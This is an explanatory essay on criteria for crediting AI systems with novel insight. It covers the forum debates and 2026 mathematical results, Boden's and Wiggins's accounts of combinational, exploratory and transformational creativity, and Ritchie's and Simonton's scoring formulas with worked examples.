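# Criteria for judging whether an AI system has had a novel insight

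## Why do claims of AI insight end in dispute?

A novel insight is an idea that is new, valuable and not obvious beforehand. People credit mathematicians, scientists and artists with such insights, usually without writing down what earned the credit. In recent years they have begun to ask whether large language models (LLMs) deserve the same credit. LLMs are AI systems that learn to continue passages of text by training on enormous quantities of it, and developers then train them further to answer questions, write programs and prove theorems. Researchers in computational creativity, the study of creative behaviour in machines, have worked on definitions for decades, and the best known come from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. People arguing about LLMs have mostly not used these definitions. One person reports a discovery, another explains why it does not count, and they state their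 standards only afterwards, if at all.

An exchange in February 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI researchers write, followed this pattern. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, had written that LLMs "have never done anything important". Wyeth said they had proved no theorem that anyone cares about and, despite all they had memorised, had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, asked for counterexamples in which an LLM had produced an insight that helped a scientific or mathematical project and was not available anywhere else. Demski offered a second-hand story about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work, found no solution online, and asked an LLM. It gave a plausible explanation of the fault and suggested a change to the setup, which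 worked. The chemist assumed that the model had taken the idea from a web page, but never found one, even after searching again with the details of the answer.

Other participants added examples, and most met an objection. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz had praised a cancer therapy idea from OpenAI's o1-pro model; sceptics replied that Unutmaz was an enthusiastic early tester and asked whether the idea had worked. Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, had given a team of microbiologists five hypotheses, one of which matched a finding the team had verified but not yet published. One participant answered that if a model offers enough hypotheses, one of them will sound right to people who already know the answer. Another found that the team had published a related result earlier and had given it to the system. Another example was FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system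 in which an LLM writes millions of small programs and an evolutionary search keeps the best. It had found a set of 512 points for the eight-dimensional case of the cap-set problem, which is to find the most points one can choose in a certain finite grid with no three in a line. The objection was that the LLM was one part of a larger system, and that DeepMind could not simply keep running that system to get more theorems.

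A mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez drew the longest argument. An LLM had proposed an interesting conjecture and then, without having seen the authors' proof, found one they thought clearer and more elegant. They had also picked that proof out of a lot of rubbish. Wyeth granted that the case called for a slight change of mind, but noted that humans had proved the result first and that it might not have been new. The participant who had raised the paper argued that mathematicians also work by something close to brute search, thinking up five half-formed generalisations, rejecting four, and noticing something useful while failing with the fifth. If a person and an LLM divide that work, it is hard to see why the person should get all the credit.

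Most of these objections are fair individually, but they concern different things: whether the idea works, who selected it, how much the LLM contributed, and whether anyone had the idea before. Nobody had said in advance which objections an example would have to survive. One participant complained that any example can be argued against, and asked what exactly a novel insight is. Wyeth then said that proving any open conjecture in mathematics "which was not constructed for the purpose" would count, though this was not a hard line.

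### What became of the standard

By late October 2025, Wyeth had a list of reasons for doubting reports that an LLM had proved an important conjecture. Wyeth wrote that at least one had applied in every case so far: the model had only written code to enumerate cases or improve a bound; an expert had worked with it for so long that nobody could tell who had led the work; the result was not new, or humans immediately improved it or proved it independently; or no one seemed to care about the result.

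Some of the complaints on this list follow from the February standard, because a result that somebody already has is no longer an open conjecture, and improving a bound doesn't prove a conjecture. The complaints about expert steering and lack of interest in the result don't follow from it, since "any open conjecture" sets no condition on either. But the original post had spoken of theorems that someone cares about. So there were two standards from the beginning, and an example could meet the looser one but fail the stricter one.

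Many of the early reports of AI insight in 2026 concerned problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He posed thousands, many of which Thomas Bloom now lists on a website. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, recalled that people could at first laugh off the AI solutions, because in many cases the model had only found an answer already in the literature. Other solutions were original, but people discounted them as easy or isolated. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said the open problems that AI had helped to resolve were at about the level of a middling or easy question in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A mathematician interviewed by Scientific American said that solving an Erdős problem does not necessarily have broader implications.

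In March the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). Knuth had not made up the problem to test a machine. It is hard to deny that the solution meets Wyeth's standard as worded, though few people outside the subject would have cared about the problem.

The stricter standard went unmet for two more months. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that on 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Litt's tone changed in response, and Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes him calling the refutation the first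 result produced autonomously by an AI "that I find exciting in itself". One could still make the pedantic objection that the model refuted a conjecture rather than proved one.

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, produced with Claude's help. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The hypothesis, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, dates from 1859, so nobody could have constructed it for an LLM to prove, and mathematicians clearly care about it. The remaining question is how much of the work was Alpöge's, which the February standard did not cover.

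Wyeth's doubts were common in early 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been asking why systems that have memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a cure. In *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen passed on Patel's report that no one had given a good answer. Cowen had once quipped that the models had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but he was now less sure. Patel's question is narrower than Wyeth's claim because it concerns only connections between known facts, and a long-standing conjecture can be resolved without connecting distant fields in this way. The question was also soon out of date. By August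 2026 the evaluation organisation METR was quoting a version of it, in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), to show how much had changed in a year.

In April 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that top scientists were getting "legitimately good and useful novel ideas" from the company's newest models. The policy research organisation RAND replied in June with a commentary, *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025). It grants that discovery looks like a good test of machine intelligence, since an experiment or a proof settles whether a prediction was right, whereas developers can game examinations and the worth of art is a matter of taste. But it argues that "novel" and "useful" are hard to judge. Anyone can combine a few known facts into a correct new one. Finding a result that matters is harder, and researchers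 judge what matters partly by beauty and fashion. The commentary therefore predicts that for several years some experts will call the models' ideas groundbreaking while others call the same ideas obvious, that outsiders will be unable to tell who is right, and that nobody will be able to work out afterwards how much credit the model deserved.

The commentary's forecast was accurate for the following year. But its author was too pessimistic in doubting that an indisputable demonstration would come "any time soon", because the Riemann proof came seventeen months later. Neither the correctness nor the importance of that proof can be disputed. The commentary's predictions about the novelty of ideas and about credit have held up better.

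### Correctness, insight and capability

People would argue less if they distinguished three claims that reports of AI discovery usually combine: that the result is correct, that it is an insight, and that the system can do similar things again.

Correctness is the easiest criterion to settle, at least in mathematics, where a program such as Lean can check a formal proof, but it is weak evidence of insight. A computer that works through ten thousand cases may prove a theorem that nobody learns anything from. Insight can also come without a finished result, as when somebody proposes a good conjecture that others prove. Ghrist and colleagues credited their LLM with a contribution of this kind, among others. The test in RAND's commentary is whether an idea, once explained in words, would lead a person to say "I get it now" and build on it. By that measure AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting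 protein shapes, is a great computational achievement but not clearly a conceptual one.

To claim a capability is to say that an AI system can do a certain kind of thing, not just that it once did. One commenter in the discussion around Wyeth's post made this point by comparing a generator of random words, which will eventually print an insight, to a stopped clock, which is right twice a day but no use for telling the time. The commenter thought the question was whether anyone could get an LLM to produce and recognise insights by itself at least as often as human scientists do.

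If each idea a system proposes has an independent probability *p* of being good, the probability of at least one good idea among *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, this probability is about 63 per cent for a thousand ideas and more than 99 per cent for five thousand. A system that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 will therefore almost certainly be credited with a success if many people use it and somebody picks out the good idea. To judge the system's capability, one needs to know how many attempts there were and who selected the result.

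Single cases still matter. Wyeth had claimed "precisely zero" insights, which one genuine example would refute, so Demski's request was the right response to what Wyeth wrote. The claim that AI systems never have insights needs different evidence from the claim that they don't reliably have them. Someone who retreats from the first claim to the second should acknowledge the change, even though the new position may well be better.

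For this reason, METR's note of August 2026 compares the pace of discovery across fields, whether or not anyone credits an AI. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 in 2026 up to 24 June, of which 15 showed some sign of AI involvement. In mathematics, METR went through five existing lists of open problems and found three that people had solved with AI in 2026, which it calls weak evidence of acceleration. Seven series of records in algorithmic efficiency showed no clear change of pace. Such counts come closer to measuring a capability than any anecdote does, but they measure people and models together, and a rise may only mean that someone spent more money on looking. METR thinks it is hard to test the models directly, because so much depends on which problems the tester picks, whether the answers were in the training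 data, how much computing the model may use, and how the work is split between the model, the software around it and human experts.

### What a criterion has to do

An operational criterion states what to observe or measure, and what result counts, so that two people can apply it the same way. "Conceptual knowledge production", which Wyeth also gave as the standard, is not operational, because two readers could agree on every fact about a proof and still disagree on whether it qualifies. "Proving any open conjecture not constructed for the purpose" is much closer, but it would still need to specify where the conjecture must have appeared and by what date, who searches the literature for an earlier proof and for how long, what counts as checking the new proof, and how much help a human may give. Most of Wyeth's later reasons for doubt answer these questions, but Wyeth gave them only after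 the results were in.

Being operational is not enough, since people can apply a bad rule with perfect consistency. A stable criterion also passes four tests.

A criterion passes the test of agreement between judges if competent people who apply it separately reach the same verdict. It fails if two immunologists read the same AI proposal and one calls it a new paradigm while the other calls it a textbook idea.

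A criterion is constant over time if it gives the same verdict whenever someone applies it, and in particular both before and after the answer is known. If an expert rates a problem as very hard in January, then calls its solution routine in June without having learned of any earlier work, the criterion is not constant.

If "insight" means the same thing for humans and AI, the same achievement must get the same verdict whoever produced it. A panel breaks this rule when it rejects a model's proof for combining known techniques but accepts a professor's proof that does the same. Wyeth's suspicion of results that humans quickly improve has the same problem, because mathematicians routinely improve each other's results.

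Once developers train systems to meet a criterion, it matters whether a system can meet it without having an insight. For instance, if a score rewards unusual combinations of words, a developer can raise it by training a model to write unusual nonsense.

### Revising a standard and moving it

People who demand more after each AI success are often accused, sometimes rightly, of moving the goalposts. But a criterion can be poor, and a machine that meets it may be the first to reveal the flaw. Suppose the criterion is proving a published conjecture. A script prints thousands of statements that no one has ever tried to prove, its owner publishes them as conjectures, and an LLM proves a few hundred. It would then be sensible to also require that mathematicians had already worked on the problem, because the criterion would be just as flawed if a person had written the proofs.

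Several signs distinguish a legitimate change to a standard from an evasion. The people proposing the change can explain what was wrong with the old standard without mentioning machines, and they are ready to apply the new one to human results too, including famous ones that it might demote. They write the new standard down before the next result arrives. They also still accept that the system met the old standard, though they now think the new one is more informative. Dismissing the first Erdős "solutions" did not change the standard, because a problem already answered in the literature was not open. The complaint that a proof came from trying many things until one worked is more doubtful. It may describe the model's method correctly, but as a reason to withhold credit it would also count against mathematicians who reject four ideas in five.

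Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, provides a mixed case. In August 2026 OpenAI had just announced solutions to ten major problems, and Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called them "extraordinarily impressive". Gowers also described how experts often react to such solutions: amazement, followed on closer inspection by the view that the approach was not all that novel and that a suitable expert with the right small hint could have found it quite easily. Gowers then set a further standard. LLMs would have cleared the remaining hurdle if one produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which completely eclipsed the earlier bounds, used a method unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and set off a flurry of work by others. (FunSearch's 512 points, which the forum had waved away eighteen months before, belong to the same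 problem.)

This is a good way to revise a standard, because the old verdict stands and the new condition, which uses a human achievement as its measure, was published before the result. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* called the standard falsifiable, and part of it is. Anyone can check whether a new bound surpasses an old one and count the papers that follow. But only Gowers can report whether a method surprises him, and for the broader class of proofs that would impress, the post says only that "we'll recognise it when we see it". The Next Web expects that when such a proof appears, people will argue about whether the method was in the training data all along.

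## What kinds of new idea does creativity research distinguish?

Gowers is waiting for a proof whose method surprises an expert, and surprise is also part of the best-known definition of creativity. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden defines creativity as an ability to produce ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable. Her "ideas" include scientific theories, jokes and recipes. She thinks we should ask how creative an idea is, and in what way, rather than whether it is creative, which she considers the wrong question.

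An idea can be new in two senses. It is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, even if others have had it before. It is H-creative (H for historical) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to somebody knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The remark isn't H-creative, because Shakespeare wrote it first, but it still shows real imagination. Boden would think less of it if an adult had steered the conversation and supplied some of the ideas. Historians mostly care about H-creativity, but Boden cares more about P-creativity because she wants to know how minds produce ideas.

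The distinction helps with the early disputes about Erdős problems. A model that copies a solution from its training data has been creative in neither sense. If it independently works out a proof published decades ago in an obscure journal, it has been P-creative but not H-creative. P-creativity is arguably more informative for a capability claim, because an earlier proof doesn't make the problem easier for a model that never saw it. But P-creativity is harder to establish, since one has to know what the model had already learned. People can check H-creativity against the literature, though they first have to decide which literature counts.

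### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also separates three kinds of surprise. An idea may be improbable, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. It may fit a familiar way of thinking, though nobody had realised it could. Or it may seem impossible, so that people wonder how anyone could have thought of it. She matches each kind of surprise to a different way of producing ideas.

Combinational creativity surprises us by joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, cites William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump and the model of the atom as a small solar system. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes a case close to what Dwarkesh Patel was asking for. In 1986 Don Swanson connected research on fish oil and blood viscosity with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, although no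 publication had linked fish oil to the syndrome directly. Boden adds that a combination needs an intelligible link between its parts. A computer can pair concepts at random indefinitely, but nearly all the pairs will be pointless.

Exploratory creativity is a search within what Boden calls a conceptual space, a way of thinking that a group already shares and whose rules are mostly unwritten. Proving a theorem from accepted axioms is one example. Boden's scientific example is BACON, a family of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues began developing in the 1970s. BACON searched the data of historical experiments for a constant or a straight-line relationship, and tried ratios and products if it found neither. It rediscovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law of planetary motion this way. Boden acknowledges the objection that the scientists had done something harder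 by asking whether mathematics describes nature at all, a question BACON's programmers had already answered for it.

Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. Boden's favourite example is August Kekulé's nineteenth-century proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Chemists had assumed that such molecules were strings, and his proposal opened up aromatic chemistry. In mathematics the standard example is non-Euclidean geometry, which came from altering one of Euclid's axioms. Boden (1994), in *Creativity*, lists ways to change a rule, including dropping it, negating it, weakening it, and substituting a different number or chemical element.

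People tend to rank transformation highest, and Boden calls it the "sexiest" kind, but she also says that professional scientists spend nearly all their time exploring, and that even Crick and Watson did. She admits that there is no clear line between exploring and transforming, because any change to a rule, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. For example, Palladio used almost no curves, so adding semi-circular window bays to a villa in his style breaks a rule, but the villa is still obviously Palladian. Boden calls this "tweaking" and counts it as exploration. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental, and two judges could disagree about that even if they agreed on every fact about the idea.

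### Wiggins's formal version

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, tried to make Boden's theory precise. He starts with a universe, *U*, which contains every possible concept, including unfinished ones and an empty concept from which a search can begin. Three sets of rules apply to it:

- *R* defines the accepted space. It gives each concept a score from 0 to 1, and the concepts that score at least 0.5 make up the conceptual space *C*. In symbols, *C* = {*c* in *U* : *R*(*c*) ≥ 0.5}.
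- *T* describes how a particular creator moves about. It takes a list of concepts and returns the concepts to consider next. Applying it over and over, starting from the empty concept, yields everything that this creator can reach.
- *E* says which concepts are valuable.

A community shares *R*, but each individual has their own *T*. An expert organist and a beginner may both know the rules of a Bach chorale, but only the expert can harmonise a melody at sight.

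The separation shows that a creator can fail for different reasons. If nothing in *C* is valuable, searching it won't help, and *R* or *E* has to change. If *C* contains valuable concepts that *T* never reaches, the creator needs a better technique. *T* may also lead outside *C*, which Wiggins calls aberration. If the community likes what the creator finds there, it may revise *R* to include it.

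Transformation is then also a search. People write rules in some language, so the possible sets of rules form a universe of their own. We can search it the same way, using higher-level rules that specify which rule sets are well formed, how to get from one to another, and which changes are worthwhile. At a minimum, a change is worthwhile if the new *R* and *T* lead to at least one new concept that *E* values. Wiggins concludes that transformational creativity is exploratory creativity applied to sets of rules. Boden replied that a difference remains, because exploration keeps all the initial rules and transformation changes some of them. That is true, but the difference then depends on which rules somebody wrote down at the start.

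Kekulé's ring illustrates this. A benzene molecule has six carbon atoms and six hydrogen atoms. Let *U* be all the ways of joining them, and let *E* favour structures that explain how benzene behaves. Suppose one historian defines *R* as the conditions that every carbon has four bonds, every hydrogen has one, and the carbons form an open chain. The ring is then outside *C*, and a chemist can reach it only by dropping the open-chain condition, so Kekulé's idea counts as transformational.

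Suppose another historian thinks that *R* specified only how many bonds each atom forms, and that building molecules as chains was just a habit, which belongs in *T*. On this view, the ring was already in *C*, because its alternating single and double bonds give each carbon four bonds. Kekulé only had to add one move to *T*, joining the two ends of a chain. Wiggins also calls this a transformation, but of one person's technique rather than of the field. If chemists already had that move and hadn't tried it here, Kekulé was only exploring. The molecule, the evidence and the value of the idea are the same in every version. Choosing between these versions requires knowing which rules the chemists of the time held.

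Wiggins also doubts that transformation is always the greater achievement. A change to *R* may add only one unimportant concept to the space, while a difficult search within the old space may find something nobody else could have reached.

Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024) meet the same difficulty in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*. They say that transformation occurs when a scientist replaces one hypothesis with another after more experience. They concede that in real cases one can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only by fixing when exploration starts. If an LLM's exploration starts with training, the constant changes in its hypotheses as it learns count as transformation, but if it starts when a user types a question, those changes were only preparation. Anyone using a criterion that mentions transformation therefore has to write down both the rules and the starting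 point before seeing the idea.

### How fundamental is a rule?

In a 1994 lecture, Boden suggests a way to judge depth less subjectively. Her example is a grammar, written by two researchers, that generates houses in the style of Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie Houses. The designer must decide about fireplaces early, because many other decisions depend on them, and adds balconies near the end. Changing a fireplace is therefore more fundamental than adding a balcony.

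*Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) quantifies this idea. It represents a science as a network of constraints, with an arrow from each constraint to those it depends on and no loops. Axioms are the constraints that depend on no others. A constraint's transformative potential is the number of others that depend on it, directly or indirectly. In Euclidean geometry, for example, the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees depends on the parallel postulate, which states that exactly one parallel to a line passes through a point outside it. Changing the postulate therefore requires revising the rule about triangles. Similarly, Newton's formula for momentum, *p* = *mv*, depended on the assumption of absolute space and time. When Einstein replaced that assumption, the formula became *p* = *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

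Schapiro and colleagues prove that the constraint with the greatest potential is always an axiom. Any rule that is not an axiom depends on some other constraint. Everything that depends on the rule also depends on that constraint, and so does the rule itself, so the constraint has at least one more dependant than the rule. Repeating this step eventually leads to an axiom.

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost immediately from the way Schapiro and colleagues count. It doesn't imply that every axiom matters more than every rule, since an axiom that nothing depends on scores zero. Two people who count from the same network will get the same answer, but they may draw different networks. For example, given Euclid's other axioms and the usual assumptions about length, a textbook author can take the 180-degree rule as an axiom and derive the parallel postulate from it, which reverses their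 positions. The researchers expect their approach to work best in formal subjects such as mathematics and computer science. They intend it to explain why a discovery changed so much, without reconstructing how anyone made it.

### A definition without value

*Improbable Creativity* (Dorin and Korb, 2009) defines creativity without reference to value, as introducing and using a "framework", meaning any procedure with an element of chance that generates patterns. The framework must be fairly likely to produce patterns that earlier frameworks were less likely to produce. The less likely the earlier frameworks were to produce them, the more creative the new one is. Negative numbers, fractions and the square root of −1 count as highly creative by this standard, because the arithmetic that came before them could not generate their consequences at all.

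Dorin and Korb exclude value from creativity mainly because an audience decides it, often long afterwards, whereas whatever makes an act creative must belong to the act. Critics and historians systematically underrated the work of women. If value were part of creativity, those women would have been less creative than men until opinion changed, and Copernicus would have become more creative after his death. Dorin and Korb don't object to the term "valued creativity", but they want to be able to call an idea creative and worthless. *Measuring creativity* (Moruzzi, 2020) also avoids relying on outsiders' opinions of the product, and looks at the process that led to it.

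Leaving value out of the definition makes the criterion more stable, because a verdict on novelty need not change when fashions do. But it also lets rubbish qualify. A program that prints long strings in an alphabet of its own would count, because it makes likely what was previously very unlikely. Dorin and Korb discuss a similar case, Racter, a program that filled templates with random words, and reply that its range was narrow and its novelty soon ran out. This explains why readers got bored, but not what was wrong with the first page. A definition of insight has to include value, though it can do so as a separate condition with its own test.

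Dorin and Korb also hold that it doesn't matter how somebody found the new framework, even if it was by brute-force search. Wiggins disagrees. He thinks a creator must in some sense be aware of its own rules to transform them, and he classes happy accidents as serendipity. People who discount an AI's proof because it came from trying many things are closer to Wiggins. Both positions are hard to apply, because nobody knows how to check whether a system is aware of its rules, and nobody can calculate the probability that the mathematics of 2025 would have produced a given proof.

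### Can language models only recombine?

Sceptics often say that LLMs can only rearrange what they have read. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, published in November, give this argument a formal version. They say that a task lies beyond a model's "novelty horizon", so that the model cannot reliably do it, if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The answer lies outside the convex hull of the training data. The convex hull of a set of points is everything one can reach by taking weighted averages of them. For three points it is the triangle between them.
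- The task requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the training data don't contain.
- The task concerns events, theories or data that became available only after the training cutoff.

The strongest version of the argument is that training rewards a model for predicting text like the text it has seen, so on questions that text doesn't cover, the model has learned nothing that would help it pick the true continuation from many plausible ones. A larger model or a better prompt would not supply the missing information. Conceptual revolutions are the worst case, because the older literature favors other conclusions.

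Kimuya and colleagues tested this on an electrical short circuit with diodes across it. They had a model of the GPT-5.2 class write programs to simulate the measurements, first from the nominal voltages and currents alone and then from the full experimental procedure. They then compared the output with real data. In a real experiment the errors in voltage and current are independent, so the readings depart slightly from Ohm's law, here by about 0.006 ohms. In the simulated data the discrepancy was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is rounding error, because the program had calculated one quantity from the others. Even with the full procedure, the model kept every voltage below 0.3 volts and missed the range in which the diodes matter.

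This is a good reason not to accept an LLM's invented data as measurements, but it is weak evidence about ideas. A physicist who had never run the experiment could not have supplied its noise either, and none of the three datasets came from a person given the same task. The condition about convex hulls is also doubtful. A child who learns addition from sums below 100 can add 250 and 300, although no average of the examples gives 550, because the child has learned a rule. The definition assumes that LLMs don't learn rules, but this should be tested by experiment. It also doesn't specify which coordinates to use when placing ideas in a space, and a different choice could move an idea across the horizon.

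Recombination is a recognised kind of creativity. In 2009 Boden thought it would be the hardest kind for computers, because picking out the interesting combinations takes a store of knowledge that no AI system then had. LLMs have since acquired much of that knowledge. In *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models*, Chutaux (2026) starts from the fact that models recombine patterns and concludes that we should judge their creativity relative to the material they learned from.

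The sceptic can answer that combination is not enough. Boden argued in 1994 that theories of combination explain improbable ideas but not seemingly impossible ones like Kekulé's. She added, though, that such ideas are impossible only relative to the old space, so a mind that can also change its rules could have them. If Wiggins is right, changing the rules is also a search, and a system that can write rules down can in principle edit and recombine them. But King describes getting a machine to transform its own representational language as an unresolved problem.

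The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the novelty horizon. An OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture and, as Yates reported, Claude helped Levent Alpöge to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that Kimuya and colleagues published their paper. No model could have read either proof beforehand, so a literal reading of the condition about the training cutoff puts both beyond the horizon. If the proofs instead fall within it because they follow from axioms and techniques that the models had read about, then so does every other theorem that those axioms and techniques can prove, and the horizon excludes very little mathematics. Kimuya and colleagues say that anyone who reports that an LLM has crossed the horizon must show that its architecture has fundamentally changed. This requirement protects the theory from counterexamples without explaining them.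 It would be better to argue that a model working with a proof checker is a hybrid system, which they would welcome, and to limit the claim to LLMs without such tools.

These results do not show that AI systems have been transformational. A proof that Lean accepts does not change the rules of logic or the standard axioms, so at that level it is exploration. So is nearly every proof by a human mathematician, including the cap-set proof that Gowers admires. A sceptic who wants to distinguish AI proofs from human ones has to talk about methods, which in Wiggins's terms means changes to *T*. Gowers made a criticism of this kind in August, when he remarked that the approaches in OpenAI's solutions looked less novel on closer inspection.

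## How have these definitions been turned into scores?

Novelty, value and surprise are all matters of degree. Anyone who wants to compare two ideas, or to set in advance how novel an idea must be to count, has to put numbers on these qualities. The formulas researchers have proposed are simple. Deciding how to get the numbers that go into them is harder, and every approach leaves part of that decision to whoever applies it.

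### Ratings and thresholds

In *Assessing Creativity*, Ritchie (2001) wanted a way to tell whether a particular program had been creative on a particular occasion. A judge may consider only what the program produced and what its programmer started from. Ritchie left out the program's inner workings because we rarely know how a person arrived at an idea, and we judge people by their work. On his reading, Boden would call a program creative only if it explicitly transformed its conceptual space, which sets a higher bar for machines than for humans. He also worried that defining creativity by a mechanism would be circular, because nobody could then find out by experiment which mechanisms lead to it.

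His framework starts from two ratings between 0 and 1. Typicality, typ(*x*), is how far an output *x* is an example of the kind of thing the program is supposed to make, such as a poem. Value, val(*x*), is how good an example it is. Researchers testing JAPE, a program that makes up punning riddles, asked judges whether each text was a joke and how funny it was, and these questions correspond exactly to the two ratings.

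*Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) does not have judges rate novelty directly. Ritchie explained that judges draw on everything they know about their culture, so their ratings of originality would measure H-creativity, whereas he was interested in P-creativity. His criteria instead treat an output as new if it has low typicality, meaning it is unlike the norm for its kind, or if it lies outside the "inspiring set", the existing examples that guided the programmer.

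Let *R* be the outputs of one run and *I* the inspiring set. The 2001 list has 14 criteria, including these three:

- **Criterion 1:** the average of typ(*x*) over *R* is greater than θ.
- **Criterion 6:** the share of *R* with val(*x*) ≥ γ and typ(*x*) ≤ β is greater than θ.
- **Criterion 14:** the share of *R* that lies outside *I* and has val(*x*) ≥ γ is greater than θ.

A program meets the first criterion if its outputs are, on average, recognisably jokes or poems. It meets criterion 6 if enough of them are good but unusual, and criterion 14 if enough of them are good and not copies. The Greek letters are free parameters. Ritchie says only that they should have "suitable" values, and θ can differ from one criterion to the next.

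Suppose a program prints 100 riddles, and judges give 12 of them a value of at least 0.7 and a typicality of at most 0.4. If γ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, the share for criterion 6 is 0.12. With the same riddles and ratings, the program passes if θ is 0.1 and fails if θ is 0.2. If four of the 12 have values below 0.8, raising γ to 0.8 lowers the share to 0.08, and the program fails even when θ is 0.1.

Ritchie saw the criteria as a set that evaluators could choose from and weight as they liked, and he thought it was too early to standardise the parameters. Some of the criteria conflict, since criterion 1 rewards conformity and criterion 6 rewards departing from it.

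Another problem is that programmers seldom record which examples guided them, so the inspiring set, *I*, is usually unknown and nobody can calculate the criteria that depend on it. Ritchie noted that if a program learns from data, its training set can serve as the inspiring set. This was an exception when he wrote, but it is now the usual case. For an LLM, the set would be an enormous collection of text, which most developers don't publish. Even with a full list, the criteria only check whether an output is in the set, so an old riddle with one word changed counts as new. Ritchie called this poor handling of similarity an important weakness.

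He also warned that parts of the framework would give trivial results for mathematics. The program HR outputs only mathematical conjectures. If typicality means being a conjecture, every output scores 1, and HR can never meet criterion 6, however remarkable its conjectures are. An evaluator would have to rate something else, such as how typical a proof's method is.

### Simonton's formula

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton took his definition of creativity from patent law. The US Patent Office requires an invention to be new, useful and not obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, Simonton (2012) kept these three conditions but treated them as matters of degree, since an idea can be fairly new or slightly useful. He scored novelty, utility and surprise (his term for non-obviousness) from 0 to 1 and defined creativity as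 their product, *C* = *N* × *U* × *S*.

To define the three factors more precisely, Simonton imagines somebody with several possible solutions to a problem. Each solution has three numbers:

- *p* is the probability that the person comes up with it. Novelty is 1 − *p*.
- *u* is the probability that it survives testing, which stands for its usefulness.
- *v* is how strongly the person expects, before testing it, that it will work. Surprise is 1 − *v*.

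The formula is then *C* = (1 − *p*) · *u* · (1 − *v*). Although *p* and *v* sound alike, one can be high while the other is low. A wild guess may come to mind easily (high *p*) without inspiring any confidence (low *v*), while a rare idea (low *p*) may look certain to work as soon as somebody has it (high *v*).

To use the formula for a whole field, a judge can estimate *p* and *v* for a typical expert. Suppose the judge thinks such an expert had a 60 per cent chance of trying a certain routine step, and the step works well, as nearly everyone expected. Then *p* = 0.6, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.9, and the score is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.036. Another result is somewhat less useful, but few people would have thought of it and fewer still would have expected it to work, so *p* = 0.05, *u* = 0.7 and *v* = 0.2. Its score is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.532, nearly fifteen times as high.

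Suppose a second judge believes that half the experts would have had the surprising idea, and raises *p* to 0.5. The score falls to 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28. Both judges still rank this result above the routine one, but if they had agreed on a pass mark of 0.4, they would disagree about whether it was creative.

Disagreements between judges also compound. If one judge rates each of the three factors 20 per cent lower than another does, the product falls by almost half, because 0.8³ = 0.512. A small difference in one estimate can also have a large effect near the ends of the scale. For example, lowering *v* from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the score of the routine result.

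Simonton distinguishes the creator's own values of *p* and *v* from those of outside experts. He illustrates the difference with a water wheel that two inventors designed independently for the gold mines of 1870s California. Hesse saw it as a more or less obvious extension of an earlier device, so he didn't apply for a patent. Pelton started from somewhere else, got the key idea by chance from splashing water, and patented it. The wheels were identical and equally useful, but by the inventors' own values Pelton's was more creative because it surprised him more. For an AI system, *v* could be the system's own expectation, that of experts in the field, or another model's estimate, and these could easily lead to different scores for the same proof.

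The formula is also relevant to the complaint that an AI system merely tried many things until one worked. If *v* is close to zero, the creator cannot tell a good idea from a useless one without testing it. Simonton concludes that creative ideas have to come from what the psychologist Donald Campbell in 1960 called blind variation and selective retention, in which people produce ideas without knowing which will work and keep those that do. On this view, trial and error is part of how anyone arrives at a highly creative idea, so it's no reason to deny an AI system credit.

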